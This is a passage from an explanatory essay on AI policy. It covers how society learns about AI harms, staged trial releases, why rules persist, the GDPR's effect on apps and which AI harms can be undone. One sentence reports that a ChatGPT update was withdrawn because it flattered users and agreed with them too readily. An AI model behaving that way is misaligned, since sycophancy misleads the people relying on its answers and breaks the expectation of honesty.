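Their policy advice depends on less precise information. Firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they do. A tax could correct this, but the rate might have to differ between industries, and setting those rates would take detailed information. A simpler policy would temporarily keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries and let the others choose whether to adopt it. Regulators would then need only a rough idea of where the damage would be worst.

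### Whether people can learn without using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would cut the estimated chance of one from 20 to about 8 per cent, even if no industry had adopted the technology. Arrow and Fisher made the same kind of assumption about land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning".

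Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops this assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In his main model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a year for two years, but has a 35 per cent chance of also doing damage of 30 a year. Using it for one year gives an average loss of 0.5, because 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5. But if everyone uses it, any harm will be clear by the end of the year, and the government can withdraw it. If there is no harm, which has a 65 per cent chance, people gain another 10 in the second year, which adds 6.5 on average. The average total over the two years is 6, so the government should let everyone use AI immediately.

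Now suppose nobody can withdraw AI after the first year. A harmful system then does net damage of 20 in the second year as well, which costs 7 on average and brings the total down to −1. The government can still do better than banning it. If it lets half the population use AI in the first year, and everyone else only if no harm appears, the average result is +1. (These numbers are an illustration of Gans's model, leaving out his discount for future benefits.)

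Each assumption fits some of the dangers of AI. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into a network, so delaying its release can produce useful knowledge. Delay would reveal much less about how chatbots affect education. Gans suggests that chatbots could demotivate students, but may also give them new and personal ways to learn over the longer term. A laboratory test would probably miss the longer-term effect.

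Harms are hardest to manage when they appear only once a technology is in use and are difficult to reverse. An article in Project Syndicate gives social media and children's mental health as an example. It recommends small experiments with AI while damage can still be limited, and looking for ways to make AI adoption easier to reverse.

One way to do that is to make sure people have something else to switch to. By the time a harm appears, developers may have put so much work into one design that nobody has a safer one ready. Gans would use public research money to support designs that the market neglects.

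### Who should control a trial release

A small first release is useful only if somebody is willing to stop there. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) argues that making the developer legally liable for any damage won't give it enough reason to stop if it is more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose a regulator expects a model to do damage of 50, while its developer expects damage of 5 and earnings of 20. The developer will release the model even if it is liable for all the damage, because it expects to come out ahead.

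The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate. But to get the developer to run a trial of the right size, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs. The developer could then lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the model to everyone or only to a limited number of users. It then reviews the trial results and either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. Britain's financial regulator introduced limited trials for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary trial.

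The two-stage rule does so well partly because Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer was right to expect damage of only 5, the regulator may have blocked a useful product. Their conclusion has also changed since an earlier version of the paper, in which they found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best result. The case for a trial is therefore stronger than the case for any particular way of enforcing it.

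A trial is also much less useful if the regulator can't reverse the release. In that case, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator allow a model only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, which again makes the decision depend on a disputed probability.

### How hard it is to undo a rule

Laws often outlast the circumstances that produced them. Since 1900, voters in US states have decided hundreds of referendums by margins so small that either side could have won. A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. The preferences of today's voters can't easily explain that gap, since the two groups of policies started with almost the same support. The most likely explanation is that people stop paying attention once a vote has settled the matter.

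This should worry both sides, because a bad AI rule could survive if nobody gets round to repealing it, and a legislature that decides to wait may not return to the subject. The referendum figures make it hard to assume that the chance of a mistaken rule getting stuck is small, though they don't measure that chance, since some of the old policies presumably survived on their merits. AI rules may be easier to change than most, because policies that keep attracting public interest tend to be less persistent. The EU passed the Digital Omnibus in about eight months, whereas Congress took 40 years to rewrite the Toxic Substances Control Act.

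Repeal may also come too late to undo a rule's effects. The engineer Prof Serious warns that rules made while a technology is immature can limit design choices and favour established companies over newcomers. If a rule has already driven newcomers out, repealing it won't immediately restore competition.

### What the EU's privacy law did to apps

Some of the best evidence on how a rule can keep products from being created comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It gave people rights over their personal data and allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

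*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 per cent.

The apps that disappeared mostly had few users, so losing them may have done little harm. The new apps that never appeared probably mattered more, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed and so dropped some that would have succeeded along with the failures. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 per cent, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, an NBER summary of the research. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law reduces long-run consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what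 they pay, by 32 per cent.

That last figure comes from an economic model and leaves out any benefit of privacy that users don't notice. Apps did become less intrusive, although that trend began before the law. The law's effect is also hard to isolate because it applied to any company that handled EU residents' data, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. The number of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store too, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to be the main explanation.

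Developers' accounts support the claim that the law was at least partly responsible. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey could not reach developers who had already left the business.

The GDPR is a good warning about AI rules that would apply to thousands of small firms, such as the EU's postponed duties for high-risk uses. It is much less relevant to California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to the largest developers.

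### Which AI harms can be undone

Rules on car exhaust and other pollution arrived late and still did a great deal of good. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts that as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. With AI, whether a late response can work depends partly on how the developer released the model.

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can block a user, add a safeguard or switch the model off. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the updated chatbot flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

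Withdrawing a model gets harder once people depend on it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, and so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI restored it voluntarily, and a government could have insisted on the removal. But a hospital that had built its record-keeping around a model would have a better reason than those users to ask for a delay.

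If a developer publishes a trained model, it can ask websites to take the files down but can't delete the copies on other people's computers. A government can ban the model, but criminals will ignore the ban. A restricted release can also become permanent if someone leaks the files. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a copy publicly online. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still withdraw it, but only if it can also prevent theft.

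A published model becomes less dangerous in some ways, because software companies can fix the flaws it can find and newer models soon overtake it. But protecting people against a new virus is slower than updating software, so a model that helps design such a virus might stay dangerous for much longer.

Switching off a hosted model also doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. If a model has helped somebody steal medical records, the hospital can fix its security flaw but can't make the records private again. If it has helped somebody start a pandemic, r could be close to 1 even though the developer can withdraw the model the same day.

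A developer that intends to publish a model can keep more choices open by hosting it first. If several months of testing and use reveal nothing alarming, it can still publish, whereas a developer that publishes straight away can't take the model back. The delay hurts researchers and small firms that need their own copy. It also can't rule out dangers that appear only when attackers retrain the model, but it gives software companies and hospitals several months to prepare for them.
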